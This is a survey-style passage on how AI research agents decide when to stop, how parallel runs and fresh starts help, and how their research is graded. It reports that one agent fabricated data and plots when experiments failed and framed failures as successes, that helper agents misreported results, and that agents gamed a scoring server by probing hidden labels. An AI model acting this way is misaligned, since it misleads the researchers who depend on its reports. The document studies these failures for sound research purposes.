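An agent can investigate for too long, as Anthropic's auditing agent did when it continued for almost 650 turns after finding the main cause. It can also give up too soon, often because an experiment showed no effect. Suppose an agent suspects that one SAE feature makes a model flatter its users. It steers against the feature, but the model flatters them as much as before. The agent now has four options, which differ in how much of its earlier work it keeps.

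| Decision | What the agent keeps | In the flattery example | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the test | The method | Repeat the steering on more prompts | The sample was small, or the code may have a bug |
| Change the method | The explanation | Test the same feature with activation patching | The method fails even where the effect is known to exist |
| Abandon the approach | The question | Stop looking for a single feature and examine the training data | Several sound tests of the approach have failed |
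| End the project | The findings | Report what is known and what is still open | More work wouldn't change the answer or any decision, or the budget can't pay for a useful test |

### Why a null result is hard to act on

A null result means the expected effect didn't appear. In the example, this could be because the feature has no effect on flattery, or because the agent collected too few answers, made a mistake in the steering code, or used a measure that misses subtle flattery.

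Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose a model flatters the user in 50% of its answers and steering lowers this to 40%. The agent compares 20 answers with steering to 20 without, and accepts a difference only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. This test has a power of about 10%, so the agent would miss the effect about nine times in ten. It would need about 390 answers of each kind to reach a power of 80%.

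A null result from the small test should therefore hardly change the agent's estimate. If the agent initially thought a 10-point effect and no effect were equally likely, a null result would raise the probability of no effect from 50% to 51% after the small test, and from 50% to 83% after the large one.

The danger grows when an agent gives several ideas one quick test each. If six ideas would each lower flattery by 10 points, an agent that tests each one on 20 answers of each kind will reject all six more than half the time.

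If steering with a feature has no effect because the steering code is broken, collecting more answers won't help. The agent can check the code by steering with a direction already known to change the model's output. If that also has no effect, the original null result is not evidence about the feature.

### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied how agents make these decisions in a long project. They gave an agent the main research question from an unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent couldn't look up the answer because the paper's findings weren't online yet.

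The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first, "Personas", is about whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent also had to test whether these changes affected some behaviour that it hadn't trained into the model.

The second paper is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the labelled examples it works from. The agent had to design an alarm to detect harmful changes in the data and ignore harmless ones. The agent could use the model's activations, and the alarm had to depend on something specific to this kind of model.

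Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 to spend on model calls, a separate budget for computing, and a five-day deadline, which the researchers later extended to six days. The original authors helped set the budgets. The agent could check its spending and remaining time at any point, and could start helper agents. One helper reviewed drafts and saw only the finished document and a review form. The agent could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

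The original authors rejected both papers.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |
| Share of the model budget used | Just over a third | About 40% |

The agents began to struggle when their first hypotheses ran into difficulty. The original authors thought these hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves, although nine of 11 coauthors who answered a survey beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

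### The Personas agent settled after five hours

The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods. The first method soon gave some basic positive results, and the agent ignored the other two. It ended its exploration after five hours.

One study aimed to show that training a trait into a model would also change behaviours that hadn't been trained. An early test found no such effect, so the study dropped this claim. It then used much more computing power to show that the negative result also held for larger models and for a model from another company.

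The null result had another plausible cause. The agent had trained traits such as "formal" and "cheerful" on small sets of text, some of which it had written itself. David Africa, one of the original authors, pointed out that the harmful behaviours it was looking for are difficult to produce even under normal conditions. He thought the training data largely caused the failure. To fix that, the agent needed to change its method, but it reran the test on other models instead.

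The first AI review scored the draft 3 out of 10. The agent responded with stronger experiments, including one that gave a rival steering method the same training budget. The results overturned the paper's main claim. The agent declared the paper finished even though it had graded the work below its own target. After the researchers extended the deadline, the agent spent nine hours testing a new method on three processors. The method failed, and the agent recorded the result and stopped.

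One minor finding did interest Africa. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent trained a model only on the style of such answers, and the model picked up the style without the wider misbehaviour.

### The TabPFN agent dropped six approaches in 14 hours

The TabPFN agent tested six approaches to building a detector, including signals based on the model's attention to its labelled examples, and rejected all six within 14 hours. More than 100 hours remained before the original deadline, but the agent never changed direction again. It argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result.

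Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "proof by example", because a few failed signals can't show that every possible signal would fail. But he also wrote that, in his experience, these signals don't work. The agent was therefore probably right to drop the signals it had tested, but wrong to give up on finding others. To justify giving up, it would have needed a reason that also applied to signals it hadn't tried, such as a mathematical argument.

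The agent mostly used artificial changes in the data. It proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions, which beat two published detectors on these changes. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Nguyen considered it little more than a repeat of existing methods. The alarm also didn't answer the original question, because it used nothing specific to TabPFN.

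The agent did handle one surprise well. When a test on a second model seemed to reverse its negative finding, it checked the statistics before changing the paper and found an error.

### Why reviews and time limits didn't help

Agents in the pilot runs had also committed to an approach too quickly. For the main runs, Kirgis and colleagues barred the agent from writing its paper during the first 48 hours unless a helper agent judged that there had been enough exploration. Both agents still settled on an approach long before the 48 hours had passed. The helper's approval is a weak safeguard when both models may accept too little exploration. A strict time limit might not have been enough either, since an agent can spend 48 hours on its first idea.

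The agents had many chances to reconsider. In about 15 rounds of revision, the AI helper that reviewed their drafts never recommended acceptance. It noticed several of the faults that human reviewers later found most serious. For example, it objected to the hand-picked personality traits and pointed out that six failed signals didn't show that a detector was impossible.

The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the papers more honest but left the weak experiments in place. During the Personas run, Africa observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded ..."

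The reviews were partly responsible because they listed serious faults alongside many small ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The helper also mostly returned a "weak reject" for work that the human reviewers rejected outright. One outside tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. A reviewer could instead begin with the fault that most undermines the conclusion, and the scaffold could then require a new experiment before the agent revises the text. Nobody knows how reliable the helper's verdicts are, though, because it rejected every draft it saw and might have rejected a good paper too.

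The agents had plenty of resources for a fresh start and could have given a new helper the question without the history of failed attempts, but they rarely did. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents don't realise how much they can do in a few hours, because they learn from text written by people, who work much more slowly. Agents also stop early in other tests. On PostTrainBench, where agents train small language models, the organisers had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped.

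### GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of money instead

To test whether the scaffold had caused these failures, the researchers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This time, if the agent stopped with time and money left, another copy of the model reviewed the draft and a loop restarted the agent.

GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses, so it had little left when it began testing one on a larger scale, and only a few hundred dollars for writing. Its use of a dataset with real changes was an improvement, but its experiments were still too small, and it again reported a negative result.

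The loop kept the agent from stopping too early but didn't solve the problem of how to use the extra effort. An agent in this position needs to set aside enough money for one full-sized test before it explores. With $3,000, for example, it might spend up to $1,200 on exploration and keep $1,300 for the main test and $500 for writing.

Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the original scaffold using records of the pilot runs. The model gave too much weight to a single run and made sweeping changes that didn't address the main problems. A model that overreacts to one result when running experiments may also do so when redesigning its scaffold.

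### How much five runs can show

The evidence comes from two pilot runs, two main runs and the repeat, all on the same two questions. It shows that capable agents can fail in these ways, but not how often they do. The original authors scored only the two main papers.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa commented that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, though he said he would leave that out of a real review. An agent could answer the stated question well and still disappoint someone who had a different project in mind. Such disappointment probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the AI reviewer raised many of the same objections without seeing the original papers. The original authors also had months to work on their questions. A person given six days might have produced a weak paper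 too, but the study didn't test this.

The task required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed to find an answer. This may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards writing about a negative result, but it didn't force the agent to claim that no detector could exist or to stop looking for one after 14 hours. A fairer test would let agents report that the question was unresolved. In the gene-activity tests described earlier, agents gave fewer unsupported answers when they could report that the data were insufficient.

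A fault in the OpenClaw scaffold may have done some harm. It forced the TabPFN agent's session to reset 14 times and the Personas agent's five times, and each reset erased some of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since both runs failed in similar ways despite the different number of resets. Two runs on different questions are weak evidence for that. The repeat in Codex is better evidence, but it used a different model as well as a different scaffold.

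In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for the view that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely in the near future. Their team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' records, and people with other expectations might have noticed different things. To reduce the risk of bias, the team recruited coauthors with other views and published the full reviews. A reader also commented that budgeting and deciding when to stop may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model.

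The coauthors disagree about why the agents failed. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they became locked into their early conclusions. The remedy depends on which is right. A new agent without the old history should find other approaches if the problem was lock-in, but will probably propose the same ones again if the problem was a lack of creativity. Researchers could test this by starting ten new agents at the point where the TabPFN agent gave up and counting how many propose a sound approach that the original agent hadn't tried. In the small tree search described earlier, fresh starts helped GPT-5 a great deal.

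Stronger models have appeared since these runs. The team couldn't include Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. The team plans further tests with Opus 5 and Fable 5. The pilots, which used Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, had the same failures as the main runs but much worse writing and literature reviews. Better reasoning clearly improved the papers, but it didn't correct the agents' early commitment.

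### Completing a task is a different skill

Figures from inside AI companies give a more favourable picture. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
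| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents, so the rise may not be due only to better agents.

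These results are compatible with the rejected papers. At OpenAI, a researcher has usually chosen the task before an agent starts, and can use the result to decide whether to continue the line of work. An agent can therefore complete its task even when the researcher should already have dropped the approach. The shadow evaluations left the agent to decide whether to continue. They also lasted for days, and OpenAI's success rates were lower on longer tasks.

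Reporting on OpenAI's researchers supports this distinction. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers an earlier OpenAI report, says that high-level planning was only a small part of what agents did. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews for the November report in which researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce important insights about training for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Agents may therefore be improving at parts of research that the success rates don't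 measure.

Evidence from Anthropic is similarly limited, because faster progress on a defined task doesn't show that an agent can recognise when the task has stopped being useful. The Rundown AI reports that the evaluation group METR found that progress on clearly defined tasks at Anthropic was 1.9 times as fast as in the past, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

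### Accepting good news too easily

The agents in the shadow evaluations gave up on positive results too quickly. Goodfire found that Scribe, the agent it built for its own interpretability experiments, was instead too optimistic. Excessive optimism can also end an investigation early, because an agent that believes it has succeeded has no reason to continue.

When a bug or a blocked download stopped an experiment, the agent sometimes generated artificial data and plotted the trend it expected to see. The figure looked complete, but the experiment had never taken place. The agent should have fixed the problem or reported that the test hadn't run.

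The agent also presented failures as successes. It described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of real positives it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1. If half the examples are positive, random guessing scores about 0.5, and answering "yes" every time scores 0.67. In other cases, the agent could emphasise the one input in 100 that worked.

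Some apparent breakthroughs were bugs. The agent accepted results such as 100% accuracy without considering whether the code was wrong. It could have trained the same classifier on randomly shuffled labels, which should make accuracy on new examples fall to chance. If accuracy stays near 100%, the classifier probably has access to the answers.

Goodfire uses critic agents to catch such mistakes. Writing at the time of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, it expected many of the mistakes to disappear as models improved. The later shadow evaluations suggest progress on honesty, since the main agents dropped attractive claims that their data didn't support. They also caught all five cases in which their helpers misreported results. But even when the main agents were honest about a result, they didn't necessarily know whether the experiment behind it was good enough.

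Goodfire also blames missing background, since an agent that doesn't know what colleagues have tried may repeat an old failure. A record of earlier attempts would help if it included how each was tested. An agent that reads only "steering failed" could give up on a good idea, but if the record adds "on 20 prompts at one strength", the agent can see what to try next.

### A stopping checklist

The cases suggest a set of questions for an agent to answer in writing before it drops an approach or ends a project.

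| When | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Before dropping an approach | Could the test have detected the smallest effect that would matter? | Collect more data |
| | Does the same code find an effect that is known to exist? | Fix the code or change the method |
| | Has the approach had a test on realistic data? | Run one before rejecting it |
| | Has a fresh agent, without the history, looked for a better version? | Start one with only the question and the data |
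| Before ending the project | Has every method in the original plan had a fair test? | Return to the ones left out, or explain why they no longer matter |
| | Has a new experiment answered the most serious criticism? | Run one, since a caveat isn't enough |
| | Has any surprisingly good result survived an attempt to break it? | Shuffle the labels or repeat the test on new data |
| | Is the conclusion limited to what the agent tested? | Narrow it, and list what is still open |
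| | Would the best remaining experiment be unlikely to change the answer or a decision? | Run it if the budget allows |

The last question also helps an agent avoid investigating for too long. The agent should stop, even with money left in its budget, if it can name the best remaining experiment and explain why the result wouldn't matter.

Writing these questions into the instructions may not be enough. The agents in the shadow evaluations acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them, and both exceeded the page limit. A scaffold can prompt the agent with the questions at fixed points, such as after a third of the budget, and reject any final report that lacks the answers. It should also accept "unresolved" as a result. Nobody has tested this checklist, and an agent with poor judgement could fill it in badly, but the written answers would at least show a reviewer where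 the reasoning failed.

Under the checklist, the agent could have dropped its six signals at hour 14 of the TabPFN project if their tests were large enough and included real data, but it could not have concluded that no detector could exist. With more than 100 hours and most of its money left, it could have asked several fresh helpers for new signals, tested the best ones on real changes in data, and reserved enough for one large experiment. If those signals had failed too, it could have reported exactly which ones it had tried and left open whether a detector could exist.

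## Running several agents at once and directing them

One agent may settle on a poor approach and never leave it. If several agents work on the same question, a bad choice by one doesn't have to affect the others. When each of n independent runs has a probability p of finding the answer, the chance that at least one run finds it is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ten runs that each succeed 10% of the time will therefore find the answer at least once in 65% of cases.

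The formula only holds if the runs fail for unrelated reasons. Copies of one model share their weights and training data, and often their instructions, so they may all start with the same idea. If ten runs always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 10%. Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose the model never produces the right explanation for half of all questions, while on the other half each run succeeds 20% of the time. A single run still succeeds 10% of the time, but ten runs find the answer in only 45% of cases, and adding more runs can't raise this above 50%.

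Agreement among agents is also weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn against treating ten papers from one AI system as ten independent pieces of evidence, because all ten may rest on the same wrong assumption. Suppose an agent is three times as likely to endorse a true explanation as a false one. Endorsements from three independent agents would raise the explanation's probability from 50% to 96%. If the three agents always reach the same verdict, their endorsements would raise it only to 75%, the same as one agent's would.

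### Picking out the right run

As in the pooled audits described earlier, someone also has to recognise the right answer. In the first example, one run in ten is right on average, so picking a run at random would still succeed only 10% of the time. A majority vote could do worse, since several runs may share the same mistake.

*SkillTV-Bench* (2026) measured how well different judges choose among stored runs from 14 tasks. A single run succeeded 22.9% of the time. With ten runs to choose from, the best judge raised this to 45.5%, but GPT-5.2 as a judge did slightly worse than a single run. Majority voting worked best with five runs and got worse with more. On the long tasks in *VeriHarness* (2026), voting and asking a model to pick the best run both brought only modest gains.

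When runs disagree, interpretability agents can sometimes use a contrast text instead of a judge to settle the disagreement. This takes more experiments, so the budget for parallel runs should cover them.

### How much copies of one model differ

In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran eight copies of the same agent on one programming problem. The copies' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and large gaps remained even after much more computing. The researchers then had a language model compare the submitted programs by approach, and used its judgements to map them. The programs formed five clusters, which the researchers call "idea basins", and each run mostly stayed within one.

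Their remedy combines parallel runs with fresh starts:

1. Four agents start from nothing, each with about 6% of the budget.
2. The agent with the highest score continues alone until a third of the budget is gone.
3. Four new agents receive copies of its files but not its conversation history, and again the best one continues.
4. The third step is repeated after two-thirds of the budget.

On 13 tasks with equal budgets, this method averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for the best of four separate runs and 0.47 for a single long run. On 11 of the tasks, Cai and colleagues also tested each part of the method separately. Clearing the history raised a single run's average from 0.45 to 0.55, branching without clearing it gave 0.57, and doing both gave 0.71.

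Branching needs a score to decide which agent continues, and open-ended interpretability work has none. If an agent's files record what it has tried, a scaffold could still clear its history at fixed points in any investigation, because doing so doesn't require a score.

Using different models may add less variety than a team expects. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that ideas from different models and scaffolds often covered the same parts of a field.

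### Nine agents on one alignment problem

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in alignment. A strong model has to learn a task from a weaker model whose labels are often wrong, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. The measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

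PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, submitted predictions to a scoring server, and shared code and findings with the others.

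Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000. They could also invent methods, and unlimited submissions let them adapt to the test data. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best result. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out each hidden label.

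The gains only partly carried over to other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second method tested scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues also tried training Claude Sonnet 4 with a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been noise.

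#### Different starting directions

The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine received no directions. Its agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially training the student on its own predictions. This team progressed more slowly than the directed one and finished with a lower result, though still almost three times the human result.

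Wen and colleagues measured the loss of diversity by having Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families of methods, then calculating the entropy of the mix at each point. Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions and stayed higher in the team with them. The comparison had only one team of each kind, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

#### Too much direction

In smaller development runs, agents did worse when given more detailed direction. One scaffold required them to propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a quick check and then train the model in full. Agents without this fixed sequence did better because they could test an idea's weakest assumption with a small experiment before starting full training.

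Having Claude write a list of specific ideas in advance also led to much worse results. The list leaned heavily towards a few approaches, and many ideas that sounded reasonable failed in practice. An agent that chose its own next step could change its approach after an early bad sign.

In Causal Discovery Bench, agents improved when the prompt described a five-step strategy. This seems to conflict with the development runs, but the five-step strategy added a kind of experiment the agents had been leaving out, while the sequence in the development runs mostly fixed the order of work. A scaffold may work best if it requires certain checks, such as a control, and lets the agent decide when to run them.

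### Starting agents on human ideas

In their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues found that agents did better than 28 experienced researchers at reducing failures such as deception and sycophancy. They also tested whether people could give agents a better start. The study covered ten alignment failures, including jailbreaks and power seeking. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to reduce the failure in a small model, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. The winning methods closed 26% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, with the other failures in between.

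The 28 researchers in the human baseline had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the researchers couldn't see results and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the selected method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison of people and agents.

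Another test examined whether human direction helped. In 30 runs, the agents had to implement one of the human ideas first and could then improve or abandon it. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. All the agents had read the same survey of published research, so they still depended on human ideas. The result shows only that having a person choose the starting point didn't help.

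Giving each agent in a team a different human idea didn't help either. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues ran seven teams whose five agents each had a different idea, seven whose agents all shared one idea, and seven with no ideas provided. The teams with different ideas proposed more varied methods at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for teams sharing an idea, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which means that almost every proposal belonged to the same family.

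Any of several differences between the studies could explain why this result appears to conflict with the April one. The April directions were vague, which let each agent develop its own ideas, while the August ones were complete proposals. The August agents also had a newer model, a literature survey and a leaderboard that showed everyone which method was winning. Because the August comparison used more teams, it gives better reason not to expect specific human ideas to help, but it didn't test vague directions.

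#### Does the loss of diversity matter?

The August agents often settled on the dominant method in the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. Concentrating on one approach can be sensible when it works. Scores kept rising as diversity declined slightly, and Chen and colleagues found no link across the ten failures between how broadly the agents searched and how well they did.

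The agents may still have missed better methods. In a further experiment, they could train a method only if a language model rated it as surprising. The best sycophancy method then closed 34% of the gap instead of 23%, while the best power-seeking method still closed 41%. In a separate audit by an AI tester, the new power-seeking method was much safer than the original, but the new sycophancy method was worse.

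Sharing results has a similar trade-off, since it lets agents build on each other's work but can draw them all to the same approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard from a sycophancy run, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Repeated runs under the same conditions varied by more than that, so the drop is only weak evidence that sharing helps.

### Why a measurable target makes the next choice easier

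Agents in both studies received a score soon after each experiment. They could use it to compare a new idea with every earlier one, and the researchers could pick the best run from a leaderboard. An agent explaining part of a model gets no such score, so if one agent concludes that a feature represents deception and another that it represents fiction, they first have to find an experiment that would settle the question.

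Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with clear criteria for success "crisp" and those without them "fuzzy". In the early automation they describe, people set the broad directions and the targets that agents optimise against. People also judge what the results mean for safety, which is often the hardest part. Chen and colleagues likewise say their results may not apply to open-ended research.

A score can also mislead agents. In one experiment, agents tried to reduce a model's vulnerability to prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text it processes) using a single benchmark. Their winning solution closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% on one related benchmark and made the model worse on another (−11.9%). The main study therefore scored several benchmarks together.

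Even that combined score had limits. Chen and colleagues audited a few deception methods from different points on the leaderboard, rating them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. The gains between the middle and the top of the leaderboard may therefore not have been real improvements, though four methods are too few to be sure.

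Interpretability teams that have no score can still borrow from these studies. They could give each agent a different broad direction, such as the training data, attention heads or SAE features. The agents would work separately until each had an explanation, then share their results and test the cases where the explanations disagree. Separating them at the start should prevent one early finding from shaping every run. Nobody has tested this arrangement on open-ended interpretability work.

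### An agent that improved sparse autoencoders

Some interpretability problems do have a score. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), David Chanin describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 to design a better SAE. The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Chanin used artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), built from 16,384 known features, some of which overlap or tend to occur together. A high F1 score means that the SAE's features are active at the same times as the known features they match.

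The scaffold was a loop that repeatedly told Claude to follow a task file. In each round, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes and wrote a report. The best earlier design had an F1 score of 0.88. Claude raised the score to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, with occasional input from Chanin. The final score equalled that of a classifier trained with the correct answers, which Chanin had thought an SAE couldn't match.

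Chanin directed the work mainly by editing the list of ideas in the task file between rounds. The table shows where the successful changes came from. Several involve a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested groups of features so that the smallest group captures the most common concepts.

| Change | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Start training with more active features and gradually reduce the number | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted |
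| Block some training signals between the nested groups | An option in the code, with a hint from Chanin |
| Correct the first estimate of each feature's strength using what it failed to reconstruct | Claude, adapting a 2010 paper |
| Give slightly more weight to badly reconstructed examples | Claude, adapting another paper |
| Sort features by how often they are active before grouping them | Chanin's idea, which Claude implemented |

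The correction step impressed Chanin most, because he had never heard of the method behind it. It improved performance by a few percentage points. A commenter noted that researchers had already tried related methods with SAEs in 2024, so the idea was less novel than he thought.

Chanin also had to correct Claude's judgement. In one round, a bug kept the experiment from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. Claude found the bug after Chanin suggested checking whether the code was running. It also kept building on its first successes until he pushed it towards different ideas. He suspects that hiding the earlier reports, or generating ideas in a separate session, would help. The August study tested only whether people could supply better starting ideas, so it doesn't show that agents can do without corrections like these.

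Another reader had run a group of Claude agents on the same task two weeks earlier and reached 0.989 with a different method. That method checks whether removing each active feature would harm the reconstruction, and discards about a third of them. Chanin's agent had missed this approach and stopped at a lower score.

#### What remained unverified on real models

None of this shows that the new design works better on a real language model. At its original strength, the correction step seemed to break SAEs trained on language models. At lower strengths, Chanin couldn't distinguish its effect from noise. He thought sorting features by frequency was almost certainly an improvement but hadn't proved it. Testing one change properly could cost more than $1,000 in computing.

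In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) later trained four similar kinds of SAE three times each and scored them on 34 measures from a widely used benchmark. Only seven measures showed differences between the four kinds that clearly exceeded chance, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. Two of the benchmark's tests could give an SAE a lower score the longer it trained. An agent that tried hundreds of designs against such measures would find some that seemed better only by luck.

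The synthetic benchmark is better at ruling out bad designs than at confirming good ones. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain, an SAE that fails on simplified data is unlikely to work on a real model, but one that succeeds may have overfit to the data's structure. Chanin suspected that some of Claude's gains came from such overfitting. He planned to test the changes on synthetic models with a range of properties, which would expose some of it, but the team would still need a reliable test on real models.

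## Grading the research process as well as the answer

Even a reliable score for the final result doesn't show whether an agent chose its experiments well. The agent may have reached the right answer through good choices, but it may also have been lucky or remembered a published paper. This matters little to a team that only wants that one answer, but a great deal to one that plans to use the agent on an unanswered question.

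Some graders are designed to ignore the research process. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), a model that selects among several runs is instructed to mark a correct answer "Correct" even if the agent found it by accident or through wrong logic. This is a sensible way to pick the best of several answers, but it gives full marks to an agent whose next investigation may well fail.

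### Comparing an agent's answers with published ones

Researchers often grade an agent by whether it can reproduce published findings. Haklay and colleagues tested this approach on six circuits that people had already explained. In one, indirect object identification (IOI), a small language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and must predict "Mary". The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the circuit's components and 20 example prompts, and had to explain what each component does.

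In each round, the agent analysed the latest results, stated three to five hypotheses and proposed experiments, giving a purpose for each. It could view attention patterns, apply the logit lens and patch activations. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions.

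The one-shot version received results from the same tools on ten prompts, with randomly chosen prompts for patching. It did about as well as the agent. Haklay and colleagues found three reasons to doubt that this comparison measures research ability.

The published answers may be wrong or incomplete, and an agent that notices a discrepancy could lose marks for reporting it. Earlier researchers had called one head in the model Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show it attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 samples of ordinary text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. In another circuit, 40 heads share the label "value fetcher", which means they retrieve the object in the box the prompt asks about. Over 500 examples, one of these heads attended most to the right object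 in 90% and another in 2%.

The scores also don't reflect how the agent reached its answer. In one recorded round, the agent studied an IOI head that copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. It planned to vary the order of the names to test one of its hypotheses, that the head simply favours the first person named. But both of its new prompts name the recipient first, as in "Jennifer and Stephen went to the station. Stephen gave a necklace to", so on their own they can't show what the head does when the recipient comes second. The agent also ran a more useful test with companies in place of people, and concluded that the head responds only to human names. Its final description was close to the published one, so its score wouldn't reflect the quality of either test.

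The third reason is memorisation. When the researchers asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit without running any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number and explained their roles. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall much of the circuit. For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude correctly reported that it could not recall the published findings, but it still guessed a similar algorithm. Few circuits have published explanations, and those that do tend to involve the same kinds of component, so an informed guess can come close to the published explanation.

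### Adding noise to detect memorisation

Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude was relying on its experiments by mixing each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

Suppose an attention head gives the token "Mary" 0.9 of its attention, and the shuffled copy gives it 0.1. The agent sees 0.5 when α, the weight on the shuffled copy, is 0.5, and 0.26 when α is 0.8. An agent that answers from memory should do equally well in both cases.

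On the IOI circuit, the accuracy of both the agent and the one-shot version changed little up to a noise level α of 0.7 and dropped substantially above that, so memory alone can't explain their answers. But the stable accuracy at lower noise is ambiguous, since "Mary" may still stand out at 0.5. Claude might also rely on memory only when the results agree with it. A cleaner test would use a newly trained model with a planted mechanism that no publication has described.

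### Swapping heads to check the groups

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a way to grade the groups of components without any human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to (KQ) and another that determines what information it passes on (OV). The researchers swapped each set separately and measured the change in the model's predictions:

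distance = ½ × (√JSD(KQ swap) + √JSD(OV swap))

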